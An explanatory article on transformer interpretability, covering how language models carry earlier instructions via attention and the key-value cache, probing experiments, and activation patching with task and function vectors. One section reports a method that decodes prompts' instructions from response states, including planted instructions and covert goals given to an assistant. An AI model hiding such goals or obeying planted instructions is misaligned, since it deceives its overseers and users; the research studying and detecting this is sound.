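# Where language models hold earlier instructions, and how they read them back from context

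## How an earlier instruction can reach the word being written

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It takes in everything written so far, computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Instructions are part of that same text. A line such as "Answer in French" may come at the start of a long conversation, and the model has to keep following it hundreds or thousands of words later.

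Researchers ask two questions about where the instruction is in the meantime. One is about depth. The network computes in stages, and the instruction may show up at some stages but not others. The other is about time. The model may carry the instruction along in its newer internal states, or it may go back to the original words whenever it writes a new one. People can easily mistake evidence about depth for evidence about time because of how the network works.

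### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released for download, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In English text, its tokens average 3.94 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A token's position is its place in the text.

Llama 3, like most language models, is a transformer, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and works on that list in a series of steps called layers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers; the 405-billion-parameter one has 126 layers and lists of 16,384. Layer 30 is near the top of the smaller model but in the lowest quarter of the larger, so comparisons across models use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the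 total number of layers. Some evidence supports this measure. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best.

The list of numbers at one position is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: a layer reads the list, computes something, and adds the result to what was already there. Whatever one layer adds stays available to the higher layers at that position unless one of them cancels it. Each layer adds twice. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the list as it enters the layer:

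h′ = h + attention(h, earlier positions)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

### Attention and the key-value cache

Attention brings in material from other positions. It runs in parallel units, the attention heads, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 of them in each layer. A head multiplies each position's residual stream by fixed matrices to get three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including its own, then takes a weighted mix of their values:

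softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V stand for the queries, keys and values, and d for the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ gives one score per position, which is large when the query and the key point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. If three positions score 4, 1 and 1 after the division, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the head passes on mostly the first position's value.

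Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separate from what it copies. For example, a head can attend to a full stop and copy information unrelated to punctuation.

A position never attends to later ones, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows, and software can save them in a key-value cache. *ManifoldKV* (Datta, Neeraj and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The program saves each token's key and value at every layer, and at the next step it loads the saved ones and computes only the new token's. Older recurrent networks carry a hidden state of fixed size from word to word. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes the cache as a hidden state too, but one that grows with every token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) likewise treats the cache as the model's memory.

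### Nothing crosses positions except through attention

In the two equations for a layer, the MLP works on each position alone, so attention is the only step at which one position's content can enter another's. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a theorem, checked by computer in the proof language Lean. If no chain of attention leads from an earlier stretch of text to a later position, small changes in that stretch have exactly zero effect on the later state. An earlier position can affect a head's output through its value, which the head copies, and through its key, which shifts the attention weights. The attention weight multiplies both effects, so a weight of zero removes both.

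The theorem covers only small changes. A large change to the earlier text can raise the attention weight on that text, and Xu and colleagues construct a case in which a token with a weight of about two billionths still determines the output. In that case too, the token affects the output through attention.

The only other link is the text the model has already written. The token that the model picks at the top of the network becomes the input at the bottom for the next step. If the answer so far is in French, those French words are a cue to write the next one in French, even if the instruction no longer has a direct effect.

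Some newer models, called hybrid models, are an exception to this rule because they replace some of their attention layers with recurrent ones. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes a recurrent layer of this kind as keeping one matrix per head, which it changes at each token and never expands back into separate tokens. An instruction could persist in that matrix with no position for the model to go back to, which is impossible in a standard transformer.

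This is why the usual contrast between an instruction "stored in activations" and one "re-read from context" does not hold up well. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally, and the cache is made of them. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that cached keys and values are computed from the residual stream by multiplying it by matrices that are fixed after training, then rotating the key to encode its position. In six models of up to 4 billion parameters, they generated 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, recomputing everything, and the tokens were identical. So a model that goes back to the word "French" in line one is reading an activation, and whether the computer saved or recomputed that activation makes no difference to the output. The remaining question is whether the model reads the instruction's own states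 or those of some later token.

### Re-reading, digest and relay

The model can re-read an earlier instruction directly, because each new token attends to the cached states at the instruction's positions. Xu and colleagues measured this direct route in Qwen3-8B and found that the single hop from a piece of inserted text to the output carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing that text. Their inserted texts were program inputs such as queries and documents, so the figure may differ for standing instructions.

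A digest is a compressed version of the instruction at one or a few positions, which later tokens read in place of the full wording. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), prompts asked for a sentence of a set length, and the experimenters copied internal states from a prompt that asked for one length into a prompt that asked for another. From about layer 4, copying the state at only the token that names the unit of length was enough to change the length of the sentence. After layer 18, the same copy did almost nothing. The number had evidently reached the unit token by layer 4, and later tokens had read it from there by layer 18. Punctuation can also hold a digest. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found summaries of a passage's mood at its commas and full stops, and *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) traces much of an instruction's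 effect to its final full stop.

In a relay, later positions copy the instruction's content into their own states, and still later positions copy it from those. The original states could then be dropped without losing the instruction. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested for this by limiting the cache to the latest 512 positions. Just after the states of a secret code had dropped out, Llama 3.1 8B still picked the code from four candidates in 82% of trials (chance is 25%), though its accuracy fell as the code moved further back. Mistral 7B, whose published design limits attention to a sliding window, reached 97%. When the states were recomputed from only the last 512 tokens of text, accuracy was near chance, because the model had computed the surviving states while the code was still in the cache. This is compatible with the findings of Qasim and colleagues, who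 recomputed states from the whole text.

A model can use several routes at once and shift between them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put meaningless filler between a question and its answer in DeepSeek V3, and the answer's attention to the question fell from a peak of 15.8% to 3–4%. The answer attended to the filler positions, which attended to the question.

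Re-reading, a digest and a relay draw the instruction from different positions, but in each case an attention head adds it to the residual stream of the current token, where the layers above use it. An experimenter who finds "French" in the current token's middle layers therefore can't tell from that alone which route it took.

### Depth and time

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as running vertically, up through the layers at one position, and attention as running horizontally, across positions at one layer. An attention head at layer 3 can read from earlier positions only what they held at layer 3, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, even if those positions computed something more useful at later layers.

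Later tokens cannot read a digest that forms in layer 10 until their own layer 11. Likewise, a position that picks up the instruction in layer 10 can relay it only from layer 11 onward. A 32-layer model therefore allows at most 32 hops, after which the content must come from the original words again or from the written text. DeLise and Cromelin give the maximum reach as the number of layers times one less than the window size, so a model with 32 layers and a window of 512 positions could in principle pass information across 16,352 positions. Trained models may not do this, and the results in their tests varied a great deal from model to model.

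Findings about depth usually concern a single pass, the run through the layers that yields one token. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested prompts that forbid a certain word by replacing the residual stream at one position with the stream from a run without the ban. Doing this in layers 0 to 17 changed nothing, because higher layers could still get the ban from other positions. In the last two layers, it raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 and 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed. By that depth, the ban was in the current token's own stream. But the next token starts at the bottom layer with a new stream that doesn't contain the ban, so the ban has to reach that stream from elsewhere.

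The same caution applies to work on the layer at which earlier positions stop affecting the output. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the states at "Italy" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with those at "France" from another prompt. In several 32-layer models, doing this in the lower layers changed the answer to Paris, while doing it in the top third left the answer as Rome. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier tokens barely affected the computation at later ones. Most transfer of information between positions therefore seems to happen in the lower and middle layers. The model still depends on earlier positions, because every new token passes through those same layers.

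### "Answer in French" at the 500th token

Take Llama 3.1 8B and a prompt that opens with "Answer in French." The instruction fills positions 1 to 4, counting the full stop. A question follows, then the answer so far, up to position 499. (The layer numbers in this example are invented.)

When the model processed the prompt, it ran positions 1 to 4 through all 32 layers and cached their keys and values. To write the 500th token, it runs only the 499th through the network. At the start, the residual stream at that position represents only the token itself, say "maison". In the lower layers, heads add information about nearby words and the phrase's grammar. In re-reading, the query of a head at layer 12 matches the key at position 3, the word "French", and the head adds that position's value to the stream. With a digest, the match would be at position 4, the full stop, whose state by that layer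 sums up the request. With a relay, it might be at position 470, a word in the middle of the answer that picked up the instruction at layer 11 or below during its own pass. Different heads may use all three routes in the same pass. From layer 13 upward, the stream contains information that favours French, and the top layers raise the probability of French words.

Once the model picks "blanche", position 499 can affect later tokens only through its cached keys and values. The pass for the 501st token starts from "blanche" alone, so it has to retrieve the language from the context again.

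By this point the model might continue in French without the instruction, because several hundred tokens of French precede the word being written. The language of an answer is therefore a poor test of how an instruction persists. An instruction to finish with a particular word is a better test, because it leaves no mark on the text until the end.

The amounts of storage involved are easy to work out. Llama 3.1 8B saves keys and values for 8 heads per layer, because its 32 query heads share them in groups of four. Each key or value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes, according to the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). Counting one key and one value per head:

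2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A 20-token instruction therefore takes up about 2.6 MB in the cache. At 64K tokens, the cache reaches 8.6 GB, the figure Datta and colleagues give for this model. The residual stream at one position and one layer has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 8 KB, which is 1/320 the size of the cached instruction.

A single 8 KB list has ample room for the instruction, so neither a digest nor a relay fails for lack of space. Picking one token out of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so the wording of a 20-token instruction takes about 43 bytes. The rest of the 2.6 MB is what 32 layers have computed from that wording.

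### Blocking, deleting and replacing the instruction

Experimenters try to tell the routes apart by interfering with the instruction's positions. They can reversibly block attention from chosen later tokens to those positions by setting it to zero, permanently delete the positions' keys and values from the cache, or replace the states there with those from a different instruction. The other cached states must stay unchanged, because removing the instruction from the text and reprocessing the rest would also erase any digest or relayed copy of it.

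When an intervention doesn't change the output, the result is hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues prove that if a prompt contains interchangeable copies of some content, removing any single copy has no effect. A model that still obeys after the instruction's words are removed may therefore have been reading those words before, with a digest of them as a backup. Results can also mislead when they depend on the layer. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025), replacing the states at an instruction's keywords stopped changing the output above a certain "onset" layer. The model may have already read the keywords at lower layers, which would fit any of the routes.

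The predictions below therefore assume that the experimenter interferes at every layer, after the model has processed the whole prompt, and that the model uses only one route. They also assume that the text written so far does not reveal the instruction.

| Route | Positions blocked | Positions deleted | Positions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | The model stops following the instruction while the block lasts and resumes afterwards | It stops following the instruction for good | It follows the new instruction |
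| Digest at the final full stop | It keeps following the instruction if the block spares the full stop, and stops if not | The same, but with no recovery | It follows the old instruction if the full stop keeps its old state, and the new one if not |
| Relay | It keeps following the instruction, even with the full stop blocked, if later positions already hold copies | It keeps following the instruction at first, and may lose it as the copies fade or run out of layers | It follows the old instruction as long as it reads the old copies |

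## Probing: at which layers instructions and plans can be decoded

The simplest way to look for an instruction inside a model is to read its states without changing them. A probe does this with a small classifier or regression that takes the residual stream at one position and layer and predicts something about the text, such as the language the prompt asked for. If the probe also predicts well on new texts, the state contained that information. Probes are therefore good evidence of which layers hold the information, but much weaker evidence of when the model holds it, and they can't show on their own that the model uses it.

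### Training and scoring a probe

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict how many tokens a model still has to write before its answer ends. They let each model answer a set of questions and saved the residual stream at every position and layer. If an answer has T tokens, counting the marker that ends it, the correct value at token t is T − t. The probe is linear:

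prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the saved state, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model. Training a separate probe for each layer shows how error varies with depth, but the main probes in this study take the states of all layers at once.

The score is the mean absolute error on answers held out from training. Suppose the correct values over a short answer are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A probe that predicts 6, 3, 4 and 1 is off by 2, 0, 2 and 0, or 1 token on average. Probes that predict categories are usually scored by accuracy. Many studies of quantities report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for predictions worse than that.

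Linear probes are popular because they can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activations. A larger probe might compute the answer from related information in the activations, so its accuracy would partly reflect the probe's own computation.

### Controls

Merzouk and colleagues checked their probe by training it again on shuffled labels. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by 34.5 tokens with the real labels. With labels shuffled across answers, the error was 66.5, close to the 70.2 from always guessing the median. They also shuffled labels within each answer, so that a probe could still learn whether the answer was long or short overall, and the error was 67.6. Most of the real probe's advantage therefore comes from tracking progress through the answer.

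*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a stricter check, a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, the same each time the word appears. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A large probe may do well on both, in which case its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the model represents the information being probed.

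The embedding layer is a useful control because it comes before any attention, so its state depends only on the current token. A probe that works at this layer is probably detecting a telltale word. In Qwen3-4B, the probe on the embedding layer had a much higher error than the probe that read all layers, so the current token alone does not explain the result.

A token's position in the answer can also be used to predict the typical number of tokens left, without reading the model's states. Merzouk and colleagues used a stronger baseline than position alone, which predicted total length once, from the end of the prompt, and then subtracted one for each token generated. On GSM8K with Llama, this countdown was off by 44.0 tokens and the probe by 36.6. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe was more accurate by over a token in 13, within a token of the countdown in two, and less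 accurate in five. In those last seven, reading the states during the answer gave no clear gain over a single reading before it began.

None of these controls shows that a probe responds to the instruction. Testing this requires changing the instruction and keeping everything else the same. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* with π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A linear probe at the bottom layer predicted, with an R² of 0.95, how much of a task was left. But when they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the same images, the probe's predictions barely changed. The probe was apparently relying on the images alone, even though it had passed a shuffled-label test.

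### Recovering the instructions themselves

In an early study, *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in a model's states that separates answers that comply with an instruction from answers that don't. They found one that carried over to new tasks but not to new types of instruction, and it seemed to depend heavily on how the prompt was phrased. Such a probe predicts whether the model will comply but doesn't identify the instruction.

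By June 2026, *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) could recover whole lists of instructions. It reads the layer-16 states of Qwen3.5-9B at the last 128 tokens of a response. It gets no text and no states from the prompt. A learned map turns each state into a vector that can stand in for an input token, and a copy of Qwen with a small set of added weights writes a bulleted list from those vectors. Training used about 280,000 examples. The system first learned to imitate reference lists, and then a judge model rewarded it for instructions it recovered and penalised it for any it made up.

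Coverage, a form of recall, is the share of the prompt's instructions that appear in the list, and the hallucination rate is the share of bullets that nothing supports. On 1,000 test prompts, coverage was 0.767 and the hallucination rate was 0.020. The best earlier method, retrained on the same model, had a coverage of 0.536. Counting all the instructions in each prompt, coverage was 0.977 for ordinary requests, 0.685 for prompts with an instruction planted in a document or web page, and 0.646 for prompts that gave the assistant a covert goal. It was 0.676 for the planted instructions alone and 0.844 for the covert goals alone. These scores come from the same judge that gave the training rewards. When GPT-5.5 scored the same lists, coverage was 0.735 and the hallucination rate was 0.051.

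PRISM is much more powerful than a linear probe because its reader is a 9-billion-parameter language model, which could infer a likely instruction from a hint about the topic or style. The hallucination rate would not reveal such guesses, because the judge accepts any bullet that the prompt or the response supports.

### Decoding length and content in advance

Response length is a convenient target for probes because it can reflect an instruction, a plan or both. When the prompt tells Llama 3.1 8B to count down from a given number, the instruction fixes the length. Merzouk and colleagues' probe predicted this length from the prompt's last hidden state with an error of 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for guessing the median length. On ordinary questions, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the median's. Some of the remaining error comes from random variation between answers. When the model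 answered the same GSM8K question ten times, each answer's length differed from the median of the others by 34.8 tokens on average, while the probe's error was 42.3 tokens.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025) applied the same idea to more features of the answer. Before the model had written anything, probes predicted the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, the choice of character in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question. In the GSM8K test, however, a regression on the prompt's words and length alone achieved half of the probe's improvement over always predicting the median. The evidence for a plan is stronger where a probe clearly beats such a baseline.

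Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, tried to decode the text of the next paragraph from the states of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs. In one method, they put the states into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model continue. In the other, a linear map turned the states into a vector from which a separate text decoder wrote a paragraph. They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph the model had actually written. A blank prompt scores 0.20 on this measure, and a fresh attempt with the full context scores 0.82. The transplanted states scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Giving the model the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, so a single position holds about as much about the coming paragraph as those five tokens do.

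The linear map and the transplanted states mostly recovered the subject of a paragraph. The linear map matched the general subject for 76% of paragraphs, but matched details in any depth for only 3%. The transplanted states matched the subject less often (43%) and details more often (15%). When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, they recovered little beyond its general topic.

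### How early the information appears, and how long it lasts

In *LARFT*, another study of length, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared layers directly. They trained models to meet a requested word count and probed Qwen2.5-7B before and after this training. The probes predicted the length of the finished answer from the first generated token and again from the last. The table shows their results alongside those of the other layer-by-layer probes.

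| What the probe predicts | Model | Where it reads | Result by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Last 128 tokens of the response | Poor at layers 2 and 6, best at 16, then a slow decline to layer 31 |
| Length of the coming answer | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | First generated token | Readable from about layer 10 (36%) |
| Length of the finished answer | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | Last generated token | Readable from layer 2 (7%) |
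| Tokens still to come | Qwen3-4B | Every token of the answer | Error falls through the middle third, then levels off at about 80 tokens |
| Task progress, allowing for the instruction | π0.5, 18 language layers | Average over all tokens | Responds to the instruction from layers 5–6 (28–33%) until the last layer |

Results from the robot model suggest that an instruction's words are present from the start of the network, not only in the middle. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained new probes on pairs of states, one from the original instruction and one from an instruction that named a different object. At layers 0 to 4, the probes' output hardly differed between the two. A difference appeared at layers 5 and 6 and stayed at about the same level through the middle and deep layers, falling only at layer 17, the last. Telling the two states apart requires detecting that the named object is not the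 one the robot is handling, which takes both the words and the images. The model therefore probably combines words and images at layers 5 and 6.

PRISM's results show a clearer peak across layers. In shorter training runs, coverage rose from 0.13 at layer 2 to 0.26 at layer 6, 0.55 at layer 10 and 0.65 at layer 16, then fell to 0.54 at layer 23 and 0.49 at layer 31. Even at layer 31, close to the output, a reader could recover three-quarters as much as at layer 16. The instructions in this model are most readable at layer 16 but can be read at many other layers, which fits the way content persists in the residual stream.

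Zhang and colleagues interpret their result at layer 10 as planning and the one at layer 2 as a running count. But their prompts state the desired length, so the probe at the first token may only detect the requested number. Layer 10 would then be where that position has collected the request from the prompt. At the last token, length is closely tied to position, and a model has information about position from its lowest layers. A position-only baseline could test whether position explains the result, but the study reports neither that nor a control with shuffled labels. It also used only 100 prompts, while each state has thousands of entries.

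Pochinkov and colleagues found a deeper range with a different test. They asked a 42-layer model for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They then combined the lower layers' states at the paragraph break from one run with the upper layers' states from the other, and let the model continue from a blank prompt with these mixed states. Layers up to 25 had little effect on the new paragraph's topic, and layers 25 to 35 (60% to 83% of the depth) had the most. This test measures which layers' states affect the text, which may not be the layers where a probe first succeeds.

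### Decodable information may go unused

Probes could detect a change of instruction in the robot model's states, but the robot ignored the change. In all ten trials where the instruction named a different fruit, it still reached for the original one. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the usual layout of the scene. They also pushed the bottom-layer state along the direction of their original progress probe, but the change had vanished by the next layer, and the robot's movements did not shift towards a later stage of the task.

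PRISM recovered instructions that the model refused to carry out. Qwen complied with only 9 of 300 prompts from one deception benchmark, but the lists still included 87% of the hidden objectives. The model presumably needs to process a harmful request to refuse it, so these instructions may well have affected the output.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared the layer where a probe works best with the layer where changing the state has the most effect. They tested a point of grammar, that John is the one leaving in "John promised Mary to leave" but Mary is in "John told Mary to leave". On questions about sentences like the first, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B was right 25% of the time, worse than guessing, although a probe on its states picked the right person 90% of the time.

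They then used activation patching, replacing the states at the two names and the verb with states from another sentence, one layer at a time. They measured how often wrong answers became right and subtracted the rate for replacements that carried the wrong answer. In two base models, patching had its largest effect at or near the layer where the probe did best. These were layers 9 and 7 in Llama 3.2 1B, and layers 18 to 20 and 18 in the base version of Qwen3-0.6B. In two instruction-tuned models, the largest patching effect came ten layers after the best probe. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B had its best probe at layer 16 and its largest patching effect, 37 percentage points, at layer 26. In the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, the layers were 17 and 27, and the effect was 19 points.

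The delay may occur because higher layers undo an early replacement by retrieving the original content again from other positions, as in the earlier experiments on forbidden words. If so, the probe identifies the layer where the information first becomes easy to read, but patching takes effect only later, when too few layers remain to restore the original content.

The ten-layer gap is less certain than it looks. Lu and colleagues started patching at each model's best probe layer, so they could not have found an earlier peak. In the small instruction-tuned model, the probe lost much of its accuracy on verbs missing from its training data, so the probe had partly learned which verbs go with which answer. The 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model passed that test, but it answered about 94% of the "promised" sentences correctly when results were averaged over both orders of the answer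 options, which leaves little unused knowledge to explain. The study also used only 48 sentences, none of them about following instructions, so it is more useful as a warning against equating the two layers than as a measure of the distance between them.

Changing a state along the probe's direction gives mixed results too. Lu and colleagues found that this flipped no answers at any strength. Merzouk and colleagues could change the average length of Llama's answers from 227 tokens to anything between 155 and 283 by adding their probe's direction at layer 24. At layers 8 and 16, the same method mostly produced degenerate or endless text. Merzouk and colleagues did not try random directions for comparison, and they point out that a direction that can control length may still play no part in the model's normal computation.

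### Why a probe can't tell storage from re-reading

A probe on the current token's residual stream gives the same result for re-reading, a digest and a relay, because all three end with an attention head adding the instruction to that stream.

Leaving out the rescaling steps, that stream is a sum:

h = embedding + MLP outputs + Σ (attention weight on position j × content copied from j)

The last sum runs over all heads in the layers so far and all positions j up to the current one. The routes differ in which positions supply the large terms, but the probe receives only the total, h. Different sets of terms can add up to the same total, so the probe can't distinguish the routes. A more accurate probe, or a probe at every layer, would not fix this. The limitation applies to probes that decode the task at nearly every token of a prompt, those that decode the rhyme word of a coming line, and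 those that decode an agent's plan at layer 32.

The decoded information could also come from the text of the response. To test this, Gressel and colleagues kept each response fixed and recomputed its states under two conditions. In one, they blocked attention from the response to the prompt. In the other, they replaced the user's message with a neutral placeholder. They also asked GPT-5.5 to infer the instructions from the response text alone. Results are given as coverage.

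| Type of prompt | Normal states | Attention to the prompt blocked | User's message replaced | GPT-5.5 with text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.834 | 0.919 |
| Role, style and format rules | 0.761 | 0.481 | 0.322 | 0.444 |
| Covert goals | 0.646 | 0.328 | 0.227 | 0.461 |
| Planted instructions | 0.685 | 0.412 | 0.387 | 0.536 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.538 | 0.443 | 0.590 |

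For ordinary requests, the response reveals nearly everything the user asked for. An email that declines an invitation, for example, makes the request obvious. But when the prompt contains style rules or a covert goal, coverage falls by more than a third if the response can't attend to the prompt.

Gressel and colleagues blocked every response token, including the first, from reading the prompt, so no response position could pick up a copy of the instruction to pass on. The 0.538 that remains under this block comes from the words of the response and is not evidence of an instruction stored there. The block stopped both re-reading of the prompt and relay through earlier response tokens. Separating these two routes would require letting the early response tokens read the prompt as usual, keeping their states, and blocking only the later tokens. Gressel and colleagues also changed the conditions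 that their reader was trained on, so they treat the results as a robustness check.

Coverage was 0.794 for the first 128-token window of the response and 0.664 for tokens 896 to 1,023, although only 182 of the 1,000 responses were long enough to include the later window. Instructions can therefore still be decoded about a thousand tokens into a response, but this result doesn't show how the information gets there.

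Probing many positions can at least show when information appears. Pochinkov and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 9B with pairs of paragraphs on different topics. They moved the states of single tokens into a blank prompt and compared the model's continuation with the original second paragraph. The similarity averaged 0.12 for the token just before the paragraph break, 0.48 for the break itself and 0.65 for the token just after it. The model may still have held the second topic earlier in a form that did not affect the continuation, since a state from the middle of a paragraph mostly leads to more of that paragraph.

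They then replaced a token near the real paragraph break with another break. When the inserted break came five tokens early, the similarity to the second paragraph was already 0.45. A break token has no topic, so the model must have gathered the topic from the context while processing that token through its layers. This is consistent with the model looking up the next topic when it is needed, although Pochinkov and colleagues found that a paragraph break does not always have this effect. The test also does not show which positions supplied the topic.

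## Transplanting: moving a task representation from one prompt to another

A probe can find an instruction in a model's states even if the model doesn't use it. A transplant is a stronger test, in which the experimenter takes a state from a prompt that sets a task and puts it into a prompt that doesn't. If the model then does the task, the state must have specified the task in a form that later layers could use. Researchers first did this in 2023 with tasks conveyed only through examples, and later with written instructions.

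### Activation patching

The general method is activation patching, which Lu and colleagues used in their grammar study. Suppose one prompt reads "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and another reads only "up →". The experimenter runs the model on the longer prompt and saves the residual stream at the last arrow, say after layer 14. A run on "up →" alone gives a baseline, since nothing in that prompt tells the model what to do with "up". The experimenter then repeats the baseline run but overwrites the arrow's state after layer 14 with the saved one, and the higher layers continue from there. If the model now writes "down", the transplant caused the change. Its size is

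effect = score with the transplant − score without it

where the score can be the probability of the right answer, its rank among all tokens, or the accuracy over many prompts.

The two queries differ because a state saved from "fast →" may already contain the answer "slow". It can't contain "down" as the answer to "up", a query the model had not seen when the state was saved, so a correct answer has to come from the task and the new query together. The layers above 14 can still attend to "up", which makes this possible.

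Some experimenters add the saved vector to the existing state instead of overwriting it. This preserves what the position already held, which may include information the model needs, but it can push the residual stream outside its normal range.

What the experiment tests also depends on where the state is placed. A state placed at the last token directly enters the computation of the next word, while one placed earlier in the prompt affects that word only if later tokens attend to it, so placing it there also tests retrieval. Experimenters have also patched the keywords of an instruction and the planned rhyme word of a couplet, but the studies below are attempts to move a whole task.

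### Task vectors and function vectors

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that it happens in two steps. The model compresses the examples, S, into a single vector θ(S), and this vector then steers how it turns the query into an answer:

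answer = f(query; θ(S))

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on newer models in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. The experimenter writes a prompt with several examples and a dummy query, and saves the residual stream at the last token before the answer. The experimenter then runs a prompt with a different query and no examples, replacing the state at its last token with the saved state, in the same layer. The experimenter tries this at several layers with 50 trial queries, then uses the layer with the highest accuracy for the remaining queries. The middle layers usually work best.

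*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if the model does nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than it does without either. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it, but describes how such vectors form as poorly understood.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from a similar observation. They averaged the last token's state over many prompts with examples of antonyms, then added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a better vector, they looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token:

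1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". The model can no longer work out the task as well, and the right answer becomes less likely.
3. Run a shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its ā, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
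4. Do this for every head, average the rises over all prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
5. For each task, add up the ā of these heads. The sum is the function vector.

The rise in step 3 is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE(a | p̃) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, y is the right answer, f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives that answer, and a := ā means that the average replaces the output of head a. If the replacement raises the right answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.12, the effect is 0.07. Todd and colleagues kept only 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and 100 of the 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

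They then added each function vector to the last token's state about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table shows average accuracy over six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense.

| Model | Vector added at | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Layer 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
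| GPT-NeoX | Layer 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | Layer 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The sum of a few heads did much better than the whole averaged state, which brought GPT-J to only 9.5% without examples.

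Function vectors stopped working when Todd and colleagues added them in the late layers. A vector that only made certain words more likely should still work there, so they concluded that function vectors trigger further computation in the layers above. The selected heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples, so GPT-J seems to build its representation of the task at the last token, using information from the examples. Attention weights alone don't show whether each answer's position held just its own word or a summary of the task so far.

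The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J wrote the antonym of x within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. But Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every new token, so the test doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted if they had added it only once.

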